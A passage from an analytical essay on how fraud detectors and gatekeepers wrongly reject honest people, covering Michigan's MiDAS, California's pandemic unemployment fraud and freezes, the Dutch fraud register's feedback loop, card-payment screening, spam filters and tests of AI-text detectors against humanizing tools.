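People had little chance of sorting out a mistake by telephone. The state's auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. The agency had also laid off hundreds of employees who investigated fraud while it was introducing MiDAS.

MiDAS treated a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire as enough to establish fraud, a more serious conclusion than Robodebt drew from its data. A discrepancy may be evidence of an overpayment, but fraud also requires intent, and most overpayments result from mistakes on forms, as a law professor told Undark.

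The penalties were also much higher. Kohl, a lawyer who represented some of the claimants, explains in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that the state demanded all the benefits back plus a 400% penalty. Someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000, plus interest.

### Was MiDAS wrong 93%, 85% or 47.5% of the time?

These figures cover different sets of cases. The first comes from a review of about 22,000 findings that the computer had made on its own. Michigan Public's *State review* reported in December 2016 that 93% of them were wrong. The agency had not yet reviewed the rest of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged.

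A later, broader count gives an error rate of 85% for about 40,000 automatic cases. If those include the first 22,000, which had an error rate of 93%, the rate among the other 18,000 was about 75%. Applying the 93% to every MiDAS case, as Kohl does, therefore overstates the problem.

The lowest figure is for cases in which staff had some involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 such cases that year and reversed 6,872 (47.5%). Undark gives 44% for cases with some human review.

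| Error rate | Cases covered |
|---|---|
| 93% | About 22,000 computer-only cases, reviewed in 2016 |
| 85% | About 40,000 automatic cases, in a later count |
| 47.5% | 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 |
| About two thirds | All cases from 2013 to 2015, after the reviews |

The figures are roughly consistent. If 85% of 40,000 automatic cases and 44% of 20,000 others were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 71%, a little above the two thirds in the last row. But how the cases divide between the two groups is uncertain. In May 2017, the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and only a little over 20,000 without. It said all these cases together involved about 40,000 people. Many accounts give that number for people falsely accused, but the agency upheld thousands of findings, so the actual number was probably lower.

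All four figures are shares of accusations that were wrong, not wrongful-rejection rates. A reversal also did not prove that the claimant was innocent. In 72% of the reversals announced in 2017, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many did not. Some of these claimants may have worked while drawing benefits, but the agency had no proof of it.

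### Penalties and compensation

The penalties and interest went into a state fund, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public. The state legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The fund's growth shows that the state had little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. It does not prove that Michigan designed MiDAS to make money from innocent people, since some of the penalties came from people who had committed fraud.

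If a wrongful rejection brings in money and the victim rarely appeals, its cost to the gatekeeper, *R* in the earlier model, may be negative. A gatekeeper that considered only its own budget would then gain from every accusation, right or wrong, and would have a reason to accuse as many people as possible even if there were no attackers.

Michigan stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. In 2017, it settled a federal class action by agreeing not to use the system without human review and to overturn the remaining false findings. It eventually reported refunding $21 million. A new law reduced the fines, and the penalty for fraud is now 100%.

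Another class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for harm that refunds did not make up for, since some claimants had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. The case took almost nine years. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, or an average of about $6,700 each before any legal costs. Many others had missed the 30-day deadline, some because they never received the letter. Kohl reports that the agency still considered those findings final and kept collecting money based on some of them.

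### The case for the agencies

Both agencies had real overpayments to find. In the first months of 2017, Michigan's agency reviewed 14,454 of its earlier findings and upheld 7,582. It was judging its own decisions, but it was under strong public pressure to admit mistakes, so many of the claimants whose findings it upheld probably had broken the rules.

The agency had also been criticised for being too lax. Carr writes that the state's Auditor General had found that it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The recession had pushed unemployment above 15%, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Officials had a duty to act on the audit, and a system that checked every claim and pursued every discrepancy must have looked like the responsible way to do it.

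The Australian government could make a similar argument. The department had reason to ask recipients about wages that employers had reported to the tax office but the recipients had not declared, and its manual reviews had long recovered money this way. Asking more people would have been defensible if officials had checked the answers.

The audit in Michigan justified looking for more overpayments and collecting the penalties that were due, but not assuming that employers were always right or that someone who earned money in January was still earning it in March. Averaging did not help to catch careful cheats either, because both systems relied on wages that employers had reported, and a claimant who worked for cash would not have shown up in the data.

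### Was there an adaptive attacker?

Robodebt does not support the claim that gatekeepers become stricter when attackers adapt. The scheme began by examining income that people had reported between 2010 and 2013, at least two years before it existed, so they could not have been trying to evade it. They might have learned to evade the earlier manual reviews, but the royal commission traced the scheme to a search for savings and found very little fraud of any kind. The package did target fraudsters, but through a separate measure, a police taskforce.

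MiDAS fits the claim slightly better than Robodebt does. Kohl writes that Michigan created it out of fear of fraud, and the audit suggests that the old system was missing real cases. Missed fraud can therefore put pressure on a gatekeeper even if attackers have not adapted. But neither Kohl nor Carr describes claimants learning any new trick, and MiDAS, like Robodebt, judged claims that people had made years before it was switched on. The state's need for money and the faulty rules are enough to explain what happened.

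Both cases are much stronger evidence about automation without verification than about detectors under attack. A rule that did limited damage when officers applied it to selected files went on to produce hundreds of thousands of false debts once nobody had to check the results. Both systems also counted silence against the accused, although people usually failed to respond for reasons unrelated to guilt, such as an old address or a forgotten online account.

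Adding a person to the process was not enough to fix it. In the Michigan cases that staff had helped to decide, the agency still reversed almost half of the findings. Averaging wages alone led to reversals in about 34% of the cases reviewed, and all other reasons together in about 13%. Australia's first trials of Robodebt in 2015 also used staff instead of software, but those staff could still issue a debt from tax data if the recipient did not reply. In the older Australian reviews, by contrast, the officer had to find out from the recipient or the employer when the person had earned the money.

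## What happened to honest claimants when organised fraud hit California's unemployment benefits?

California in 2020 is a much stronger test of the claim than Robodebt or MiDAS, because its attackers were real, organised and quick to learn. They stole billions of dollars in unemployment benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency that pays the benefits, at first paid many of them. It then cut off hundreds of thousands of honest people while trying to stop the fraud.

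### How the thieves got in

California's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in February 2020 to 16.2% in April. The EDD received nearly 2.4 million claims that month, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. In late March the federal government had created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme for self-employed people and others whom regular benefits don't cover. Many of these applicants had no employer who could confirm that they had lost work, and states told them on their websites that they didn't need to send any documents.

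The programme was also unusually generous. Until July, claimants got an extra $600 a week, and the EDD automatically backdated claims to the day an applicant reported losing work. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) describes a claim filed on 3 August 2020 that paid almost $22,000 for earlier weeks, although the EDD never managed to confirm who had filed it.

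Anyone with a stolen name and Social Security number could try to claim benefits. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation that spent a year investigating the fraud, found that the thieves included prisoners, amateurs who had bought stolen data online, and organised criminal groups. More than 1,700 claims used the same address. The EDD estimated that it had paid $810 million on about 45,000 claims whose details matched those of people in prison or jail. In late August it was still processing 120,000 new applications a day. Jennifer Pahlka, who co-led the governor's task force to fix the agency, saw this as a strong sign of automated bulk filing.

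### A check that honest people failed

The EDD compared each applicant's details with federal Social Security records and the state's driving licence records. About 60% of claims went through automatically. The other 40% went to staff, often because of a typo, a nickname, a hyphenated surname or a middle initial where the licence had a full middle name. Skilled thieves used software to copy stolen data exactly, so their applications matched the records.

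A fraudster could look more honest on this check than an honest worker. Pahlka's task force found that as few as 0.2% of the applicants whose identities staff verified by hand were fraudsters. Yet the prison claims alone amounted to about 0.5% of the 9.5 million claims filed between late March and December. So a claim the EDD flagged may have been less likely to be fraudulent than one chosen at random, although the 0.2% may leave out people who never replied. In the earlier model, this means *d* was below zero. Requiring an even closer match would have turned away more honest workers and hardly any fraudsters.

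### Too late, then all at once

The State Auditor mainly criticised the EDD for acting too late. The US Department of Labor reminded states in April and May 2020 that they still had to guard against fraud, and its inspector general warned California to expect at least $1.2 billion in fraud. The EDD made no substantial change until late July, four months and 5.6 million claims after the surge began. Before that, two employees had to stop suspicious payments by hand, using daily reports that could list more than a thousand claims.

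From April to August, the EDD switched off a safeguard that held back payments to people whose identities it had not confirmed. Managers wrongly believed that other safeguards would catch the same claims. The California State Auditor found that, as a result, the EDD paid more than $1 billion on nearly 77,000 claims that it later considered potentially fraudulent. It also paid $490 million without delay on 93,000 claims from people who turned out to be genuine.

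Cheap and precise checks were available. By 2016, 35 states were comparing unemployment claims with state prison records. The EDD told the legislature in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that it was considering doing the same. Michael Horowitz, who chaired the federal committee overseeing pandemic spending, told CalMatters that officials had set up a false choice between paying immediately and spending a week matching data.

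In September 2020 the EDD tightened several rules, including ending automatic backdating, and new claims to the federal programme fell sharply. Bell, Hedin and colleagues report in *An Analysis of Unemployment Insurance Claims in California During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) that the share of men among the programme's new claimants also dropped dramatically that month. They thought the crackdown on fraud might partly explain this, which would mean that many of the missing men were not real claimants.

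The EDD also told Bank of America, which issued its debit cards, to freeze 344,000 accounts. When honest claimants protested that they couldn't pay their bills, the agency asked the bank to unfreeze them all. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud. By 10 December the EDD had verified only about 7,500 of the affected claimants. Elaine Howle, then the State Auditor, later said the agency had behaved "almost like a pendulum", swinging from one extreme to the other.

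### The freeze of December 2020

In December the EDD had a contractor screen nearly 10 million pandemic claims for signs of fraud. The software belonged to a subsidiary of Thomson Reuters, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2022). The EDD stopped payments on the flagged claims without warning. Tarri O'Donnell, a personal trainer who had lost her work when gyms closed, told ABC7 News that she had received nothing since 7 December. On New Year's Eve she learned that the EDD had suspended her account for suspected fraud. The agency began sending notices in batches on 6 January, according to *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature on its budget.

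*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) counts 1.1 million flagged claims, of which 600,000 proved legitimate. About 55% of the flags were therefore wrong, and the EDD wrongly froze about 6% of all the claims it screened. Honest claimants went several weeks without money. Early reports put the number of suspended claims at 1.4 million. According to the Paso Robles Daily News, the EDD directed 1.1 million of those claimants to an online identity check run by the company ID.me and sent paper requests to another 100,000, which probably explains the lower figure in later accounts.

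The wrongful-rejection rate is a little higher than 6%, because it is a share of honest claims only. If the other 500,000 flagged claims were the only fraudulent ones, the rate was 6.3%. But CBS News reported that the EDD considered about 3.5 million claims potentially fraudulent, including nearly 2 million that it had already disqualified. If the contractor's 10 million included those disqualified claims and all of them were also fraudulent, the rate was about 8%.

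The 55% is probably a minimum. In February 2021, when about 409,000 people had verified their identities, the Pacific Coast Business Times reported that 454,000 had never opened the email and 71,000 had given up or failed the check. Only 67,000 claims were known or suspected fraud. Not replying is some evidence of fraud, since a thief has little chance of passing an identity check, but honest workers who had found a job or used up their benefits also had little reason to reply.

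Nancy Farias, who became the EDD's director in 2022, told CalMatters that the agency had followed other states' advice and set its filters "on the high end". She came close to admitting that fraudsters had caused the EDD to lower its threshold for flagging claims. But the agency's other mass suspensions seem to have caught far fewer honest people.

| Suspension | Flagged | Later cleared |
|---|---|---|
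| Debit cards, September 2020 | About 350,000 | About 16,000 (5%) by February 2021 |
| Unemployment claims, December 2020 | 1.1 million | 600,000 (55%) |
| Medical providers' accounts for disability claims, early 2022 | Tens of thousands | About 1,100 (3%) |

The first row comes from a letter to a legislator by the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), which oversees the EDD, and it probably understates the number of honest cardholders. An outside consultant had rated 72,000 of the frozen accounts as low-risk. Even if all of those belonged to honest cardholders, only 21% of the flags were wrong. The last row comes from EDD's *Employment Development Department Issues Unemployment Insurance and Disability Insurance Updates*. In that attack, thieves used the stolen credentials of doctors and patients to claim disability benefits, which suggests that some had switched to disability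 fraud after the EDD secured its unemployment benefits.

The comparison is rough, since a doctor's account is easier to check than a laid-off worker's claim. Still, on two occasions when an agency faced similar thieves, most of the accounts it froze were suspicious. The attack explains why the EDD cracked down in December 2020, but not why more than half of its flags were wrong. The EDD did not publish the criteria it used.

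### Disqualified while the mail lay unopened

Even more people lost their benefits because of paperwork. During the pandemic the EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, for failing to respond to its requests for information. In almost all of these cases, the claimant had not sent extra identity documents in time or the EDD had been unable to process them. Fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. Each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, so a claimant could send the right documents on time and still be disqualified.

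About 200,000 of these workers appealed and 78% of them won, which makes about 156,000 successful appeals, or under 5% of the 3.4 million disqualifications. As with the Medicare Advantage denials, the people who appealed were not a random sample, so nobody knows how many of the other disqualifications were wrong. Thieves had good reason to avoid a hearing before a judge, but honest people also had reasons not to appeal, such as exhaustion, a new job or a notice they couldn't understand. The task force found that even fluent English speakers struggled with the EDD's notices. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the EDD had probably improperly denied benefits to about a million workers in all.

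The EDD took these disqualifications for not responding as evidence that it had deterred fraud, rather than as possible mistakes, because thieves often can't produce identity documents. By that reasoning, an honest worker whose letter was still in a mail sack counted as deterred fraud. The EDD also told the legislature that it had disqualified or denied only 705,000 claims, a figure that left out people who had broken procedural rules rather than eligibility rules.

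### How much did the thieves take?

State officials estimated that up to $18.7 billion of the $146 billion paid through federal programmes was fraudulent, or about 13%. For the state's own benefits, the EDD suspected $1.3 billion of fraud out of $35 billion, or just under 4%. But it reached that figure by counting every claim whose owner had not confirmed their identity when asked. The Legislative Analyst's Office considered this too high and, based on the task force's work, estimated that fraud may have been as little as $100 million, or 0.3%.

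The federal figure may be too high for the same reason, though it could also leave out undetected theft. CalMatters found estimates of the total loss ranging from about $20 billion to $32 billion. Theft on this scale justified a strong response. The theft also harmed honest people directly, since someone whose identity had been stolen could receive a tax bill for benefits they never got or find a false claim in their name when they needed to apply.

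If the lower estimate is right, there was little fraud in the regular programme, yet its claimants faced the same identity checks, unopened mail and jammed telephone lines as everyone else. When an agency tightens one programme because of attacks on another, it burdens honest people whose own programme has few attackers.

### Strict before the thieves arrived

The EDD was already rejecting many honest people before 2020. Every year since 2014, judges had overturned about half of the decisions that workers appealed. From 2019 to 2021, the share was more than half in California, compared with less than a quarter in the rest of the country. In most years, between 5% and 10% of all applicants won their benefits from a judge after the EDD had denied them. That is about the same share as the December freeze wrongly hit, and it leaves out honest people who never appealed. Claims based on stolen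 identities were rare before 2020, so organised attackers can't explain the earlier denials.

The Legislative Analyst's Office blamed the programme's design. Businesses pay for the benefits through a payroll tax, and a company's rate rises when its former workers claim, so employers want fewer claims to succeed. The EDD treated employers as partners and published a 100-page guide for them, *Managing Unemployment Insurance Costs*. Federal officials, who finance most of the EDD's running costs, pressed it to avoid errors and overpayments. The state's benefit fund also built up too little money in good years, which may have given the agency another reason to limit payments. Outdated computers added to the delays.

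These pressures had nothing to do with thieves, but they influenced how the EDD responded to theft. Pahlka argued that the EDD was already extremely sensitive to fraud when the pandemic began, even though fraud wasn't a big problem then. In September 2020 her task force told the EDD to support anti-fraud measures with evidence and to consider the harm to claimants. The EDD listed this recommendation as completed, although it had just suspended 1.4 million claims without notice.

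The attackers are therefore more to blame for some of these harms than for others. The December freeze would almost certainly not have happened without them. They were only partly responsible for the document disqualifications. The rule already existed, and mass unemployment would have overwhelmed the mailroom anyway, but false claims added to the mail and to the demand for documents. The high rate of ordinary denials predated the fraud and would probably have continued without it.

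### What happened in other states

Many states introduced online identity checks around the same time. A stolen Social Security number isn't enough to pass a check that compares an applicant's face with an identity document, so such a check should separate thieves from honest claimants better than matching names does. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 million transactions from about 84,000 debit cards. It classed a card as suspicious if it received unusually large benefits and its holder withdrew most of the money in cash. It compared states that had adopted identity checks with states that had not.

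The checks cut payments to suspicious cards by 27%, and payments to ordinary cards did not fall significantly. This is the best evidence that a detector under attack can stop more thieves without rejecting many more honest people. But the study followed total payments by state and month, so it could easily miss a small group of honest people who gave up. It also covered only debit cards, which receive about a third of benefits. U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity* reports that some thieves moved to states that were slower to act, so the national saving may have been smaller than the comparison suggests.

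Arizona's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Axios reported that after the state hired ID.me, new claims to the federal programme fell from 570,400 in one week of October 2020 to 6,700 a month later. Most of the missing claims must have been false, since so many honest workers would not have stopped applying at once. In December Arizona extended the checks to people already receiving benefits, and continuing claims fell by 68%, or about 183,000, in a week. Some of those claims probably belonged to honest people who hadn't yet completed the check.

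### Who still drops out?

*State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity* (Evermore and Parker, 2026) reports that fraud remains frequent and that states have greatly expanded their identity checks and fraud detection since the pandemic. The EDD credits ID.me with preventing more than $125 billion in fraud. That is hard to reconcile with Khetan and colleagues' estimate that identity checks from the start of the pandemic would have saved all the states together about $9 billion. The EDD may be counting attempted claims that it would never have paid.

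EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* reports that 1,152,943 people began an ID.me check for unemployment benefits between January and September 2024. About 1,006,000 passed, 67,224 abandoned the check and 72,707 failed it. ID.me believed the remaining 7,028 were fraudsters. For each suspected fraudster it stopped, about 20 other people didn't get through. Some of them may have been undetected thieves, and others may have applied again or on paper. But even if only a quarter were honest people who never got their benefits, that would be about five honest claimants for every suspected fraudster.

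Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) found that neither the states nor the US Department of Labor could track people who dropped out of identity checks. In California, claimants had to leave the EDD's website for ID.me's, so the agency had no information about some of those who gave up. In August 2025 the EDD began introducing a system from another company, Socure, that works inside the EDD's own site and shows the agency where people drop out. By June 2026 the system covered all online unemployment claimants, with ID.me as a backup. The EDD promises in *Making Identity Verification Easier and More Accessible* that a failed check never leads to an automatic denial, and that the claimant can apply on paper and have a member of staff decide.

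## Who notices a wrongful rejection, and does that restrain the gatekeeper?

California's EDD often didn't know when a claimant gave up on an identity check, but when a thief got through, it eventually had a loss to explain to auditors, legislators and the press. A gatekeeper can only weigh the harm it knows about, so if it sees the attackers it lets through more easily than the honest people it rejects, it will probably set its threshold for rejection too low.

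Audits can make this worse. In June 2019, when the Dutch childcare scandal was already several years old, the Netherlands Court of Audit praised the models that the tax authority used to choose which tax returns to check, in *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019). A model for VAT refunds had raised the share of returns found to contain errors from 17% to 34% and brought in extra money. These were not the benefit models, and checking a VAT return that turns out to be correct may do little harm. But the audit's headline results were errors found and money collected, and a gatekeeper can improve both figures without knowing what its checks do to honest people.

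People who are wrongly rejected may not complain, and officials can wrongly take their silence as a sign of guilt. The consultancy PwC reconstructed 450 files to study a Dutch register of suspected benefit fraudsters. According to a draft of PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), 29% of the people on the register objected to a decision. The tax authority upheld 36% of the objections at least in part, after eight months on average. One parent who owed more than €100,000 had not objected. An official found it odd that someone with real childcare costs would not object and wrote that intent was "not inconceivable". The authority refused the parent a debt settlement.

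### The outcomes a gatekeeper never sees

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives this example of selective labels, where a decision-maker observes outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions. An employer likewise sees job performance only for the people it hires.

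A bank learns that it was too lenient when a borrower defaults, but it gets no such signal when it rejects someone who would have repaid. If it studies only the loans it made, it can find new reasons to refuse people but few reasons to accept those it used to refuse.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that statistical corrections often fail, even when the bank has recorded everything that influenced its decisions. One common correction gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but if the bank has refused everyone of a certain kind, there are no such applicants. Disagreement between officials can help, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes use of it. A lenient official may accept an applicant whom a strict one would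 have refused. If chance largely decides who handles a case, the lenient official's results show what some of the strict official's rejected applicants would have done.

The problem is harder when applicants adapt. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker publishes a model, people respond to it, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those who score above the threshold. The resulting data describe people who adjusted to the last rule and passed it, so they are a poor guide to who would pass a different rule or how honest the rejected people were.

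Some gatekeepers can see their wrongful rejections but not what they miss. A tax inspector who examines only flagged returns learns which flags were wrong, but not how many errors the other returns contain. This is better for honest people than the reverse, provided the inspector investigates the flagged returns and records the results.

### How a detector can confirm its own mistakes

The trouble starts when a gatekeeper records a flag as if it were a finding. The benefit agency in the first worked example has 1,000,000 applicants, 1% of them fraudsters, and its detector catches 90% of fraudsters and flags 5% of honest people. Suppose 100,000 of the applicants work irregular hours. They are no more dishonest than the others, but their changing income looks suspicious, so the detector flags 20% of the honest ones among them.

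| | Irregular hours | Regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 900 | 8,100 |
| Honest people flagged | 19,800 | 29,700 |
| Apparent fraud rate if staff investigate every flag | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Apparent fraud rate if every flag counts as fraud | 20.7% | 4.2% |

If staff investigate every flag and record the truth, a model retrained on those records won't link irregular hours to fraud. But if the agency treats every flag as proven fraud, people with irregular hours will seem about five times as likely to be fraudsters as everyone else, and the new model will keep flagging them. The old detector would also get a perfect score when tested against these records, because they list only the people it flagged as fraudsters.

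The error can also grow. The agency flagged 58,500 people, so it infers from its records that 5.85% of applicants are fraudsters, when the true share is 1%. In the earlier model, a higher base rate justifies a lower threshold. If the agency keeps the same detector and still considers a miss 58 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, its best threshold under this false belief flags 15% of honest applicants. If it then re-estimates the fraud rate from the new flags and resets the threshold, that share rises to 26%, and after many rounds it levels off at about 44%, even though the fraudsters have not changed their behavior.

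### The Dutch monitoring list

The Dutch tax authority built a loop of this kind with its *toezichtslijst*, a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models picked out any new signal about someone on the list and sent it to a case worker. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models, according to Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*. They call this a runaway feedback loop because being on the list led to more scrutiny, which made a finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct.

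The monitoring list was a poor record of who had committed fraud. About half of the 9,084 benefit recipients on the fraud register were also on it. PwC estimated that officials had put 2,635 people under extra supervision without first investigating the suspicion further. Case workers later found that 12% of them had been entitled to their benefits. People whom an investigation had cleared, or whose cases had closed without a conclusion, stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years, as long as people found to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

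Leaving the register was even harder. NL Times' *Thousands left in financial uncertainty by Tax office's black list* reported that the authority removed only 21 of the more than 9,000 people after investigating them. Case workers used a box labelled "1x1" to mark people who needed further assessment, but Enbergs and colleagues describe how debt collectors thought it meant proven fraud and refused those people a payment plan.

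Many suspicions on the register did have some basis. The authority concluded that 64% of the people had received benefits unlawfully and that 13% had been entitled to them, and it reached no conclusion about the rest. But those conclusions were not independent checks, since in one in ten of the unfavourable ones, a reason was that the person had not answered a request for information. Enbergs and colleagues document the loop but do not estimate how many honest people were caught in it, so its share of the scandal's harm remains unknown.

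The models used income as one of their criteria. *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (DutchNews.nl, 2021) reported that the tax office defended this by citing a statistical link between income and the chance of a wrongful application. The link may have been real, but the data would also have shown one if officials had checked poorer families more often or judged them more harshly.

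The system's designers did not learn of these problems from its results. The tax authority switched the register off in early 2020, after press reports, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. The news agency AP (2022) reported that the register covered the whole tax office, not only benefits, and that the data protection authority later said the register had violated the rights of 270,000 people.

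### Card payments

A benefit agency saves money when it rejects an honest applicant, while a shop that rejects an honest customer loses a sale. If lost revenue restrains gatekeepers, we would expect online merchants to be lenient.

Online merchants are less lenient than one might expect. The *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (Merchant Risk Council and Visa, 2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for them. About 65% estimated that they wrongly reject between 2% and 10% of orders, mostly towards the lower end. Fraud averaged 3.5% of orders. By their own estimates, many merchants reject about as many honest orders as they receive fraudulent ones, or more.

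Rejecting many honest customers can be rational. Suppose a shop sells for $100 an item that cost it $90. If it wrongly declines an order, it loses $10 of profit. If it sends the item to a thief and has to return the payment, it loses $90. The shop therefore does best to decline any order with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though about nine in ten of the orders just over that threshold are honest. A software seller, whose product costs almost nothing to copy, can profitably accept much riskier orders. A shop that expects a rejected customer never to come back should also be more lenient, because it loses future profits too.

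The same arithmetic casts doubt on the most dramatic comparisons between lost sales and fraud. Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* describes an older study, which found that $118 billion of American card purchases were wrongly declined in a year, against $9 billion of actual card fraud. But merchants lose only the profit on a declined sale. At a 10% margin, that would be about $12 billion, and less if some customers paid another way. The $9 billion also covers only the fraud that got past the checks.

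Merchants may not know how much they lose by declining honest customers. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, cites the fraud-prevention company Signifyd's figure that only about 64% of merchants track wrongful declines. Customers may not tell them either. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* reports a survey by the research firm Javelin in which 70% of one group of consumers considered fraud-related declines necessary. A customer who sees a decline as protection, or who buys elsewhere, gives the merchant no reason to change its filter.

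Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Adyen's *2026 Fraud Report* (2026) argues that merchants should take wrongful declines as seriously as fraud losses. The advice is sensible, but Adyen processes payments and benefits when merchants want more precise screening. Visa sponsored the merchant survey, and the answers are estimates, because merchants cannot know what most rejected customers would have done.

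The survey gives weak evidence of a change over time. Fraud rose from 3.0% to 3.5% of orders in a year, and more merchants put their wrongful rejections between 2% and 5% instead of below 2%. Both changes would fit the claim that attacks make gatekeepers stricter, but the organisers had also changed the sample to include more merchants from Europe and Latin America, and respondents reported fewer types of attack than the year before. The share of merchants whose top priority was to minimise operating costs also grew, from 10% in 2024 to 29%, and cheaper, cruder screening could let through more fraud and reject more honest customers even if fraudsters' methods stayed the same.

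### Email filters

Spam filters have an advantage over card checks because they usually move a suspicious message to a folder instead of deleting it. The recipient can find an honest message there and mark it as legitimate, which gives the provider information that a bank never gets about a borrower it refuses. This corrects only some of the mistakes, because many people don't look in the folder and the sender may never learn what happened.

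An email provider also has a commercial reason to avoid blocking legitimate mail. A user who misses a job offer may switch to another service, while one more advertisement in the inbox is only a nuisance. The filters that Dalvi and colleagues tested blocked hardly any legitimate mail, but they were laboratory filters from 2004, so they are weak evidence of how today's providers have responded to attackers.

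### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities, publishers and employers use software to detect text written by AI. A wrongful rejection is much easier to notice than AI text that goes undetected. A student accused of cheating knows whether the accusation is false and, if it is, has every reason to protest, whereas undetected cheating leaves no one with an obvious loss to report. The makers of detectors therefore have a strong commercial reason to avoid false accusations.

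Early detectors often mistook human writing for AI text. In 2023, a team led by Weixin Liang found that detectors wrongly flagged over 60% of English test essays by non-native speakers. Shill and Nandi (2026) cite this result in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. Later tests of leading commercial detectors found far fewer errors on human writing, and also measured how often the detectors missed AI text, including text disguised to evade them.

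Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human passages, including reviews, news and novels, and matching passages by four AI models. They ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, one of many "humanizers" that rewrite AI text to look human. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested 495 human passages from before 2022 and AI text imitating the same authors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers and the humanizer Undetectable AI.

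| Test and detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | Few |
| Jabarian and Imas: GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | About half or more |
| Jabarian and Imas: Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | About 5–21% |
| Epoch AI: Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI: GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Epoch AI: Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |
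| Karr and colleagues: Pangram | 0% | 3% | 97–99% |
| Karr and colleagues: GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | 96% |

Karr and colleagues' figures for human text cover only abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which AI chatbots cannot have written. No detector maker ran any of these three tests, although Pangram gave Karr and colleagues access to its software.

Smaller tests support the same conclusion. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every plain AI text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both products rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT, though the rates of false accusation rose when the researchers also counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Copyleaks made no false accusations and caught 71% of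 humanized text. GPTZero made some false accusations and caught 52% of humanized text, compared with 82% of text with ordinary paraphrasing.

A detector that wrongly flags none of 495 independent passages could still have a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.6%, which would mean some 600 false accusations among 100,000 honest essays. Wrongful flags have become much rarer on ordinary human text, but the tests only partly answer the 2023 finding. They do not establish that non-native writers now face the same risk as everyone else, because Epoch AI used well-known authors and Karr and colleagues did not study multilingual writers as a group.

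### Did the makers accept more misses to avoid false accusations?

The detectors seem to behave like a gatekeeper that caps wrongful rejections rather than one that must catch a fixed share of attackers. Disguised text got past them, in one test almost every time, but Pangram and GPTZero still flagged none of the old human abstracts.

The makers' statements fit this reading. Pangram promotes its product by comparing how much AI text each detector catches when all of them wrongly flag 1% of human text. It also says that it repeatedly searches for human texts that look like AI and trains on them. Epoch AI notes that this pushes Pangram's rate of wrongful flags towards zero. Detector makers can train this way because nearly everything published before late 2022 is free of chatbot text, which gives them a vast supply of cases known to be honest. A bank or benefit agency has no such supply.

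But the evidence does not show what any company decided when humanizers improved. The three main tests used different texts, different methods of disguising AI text and, at least in 2026, different versions of Pangram. Pangram appeared to catch most humanized text in 2025 and almost none in 2026, but the difference may reflect a stronger humanizer or the switch to academic abstracts. None of the tests ran the same human and AI texts through a detector before and after it was updated to counter rewriting tools. Epoch AI warns that makers can update their products without notice.

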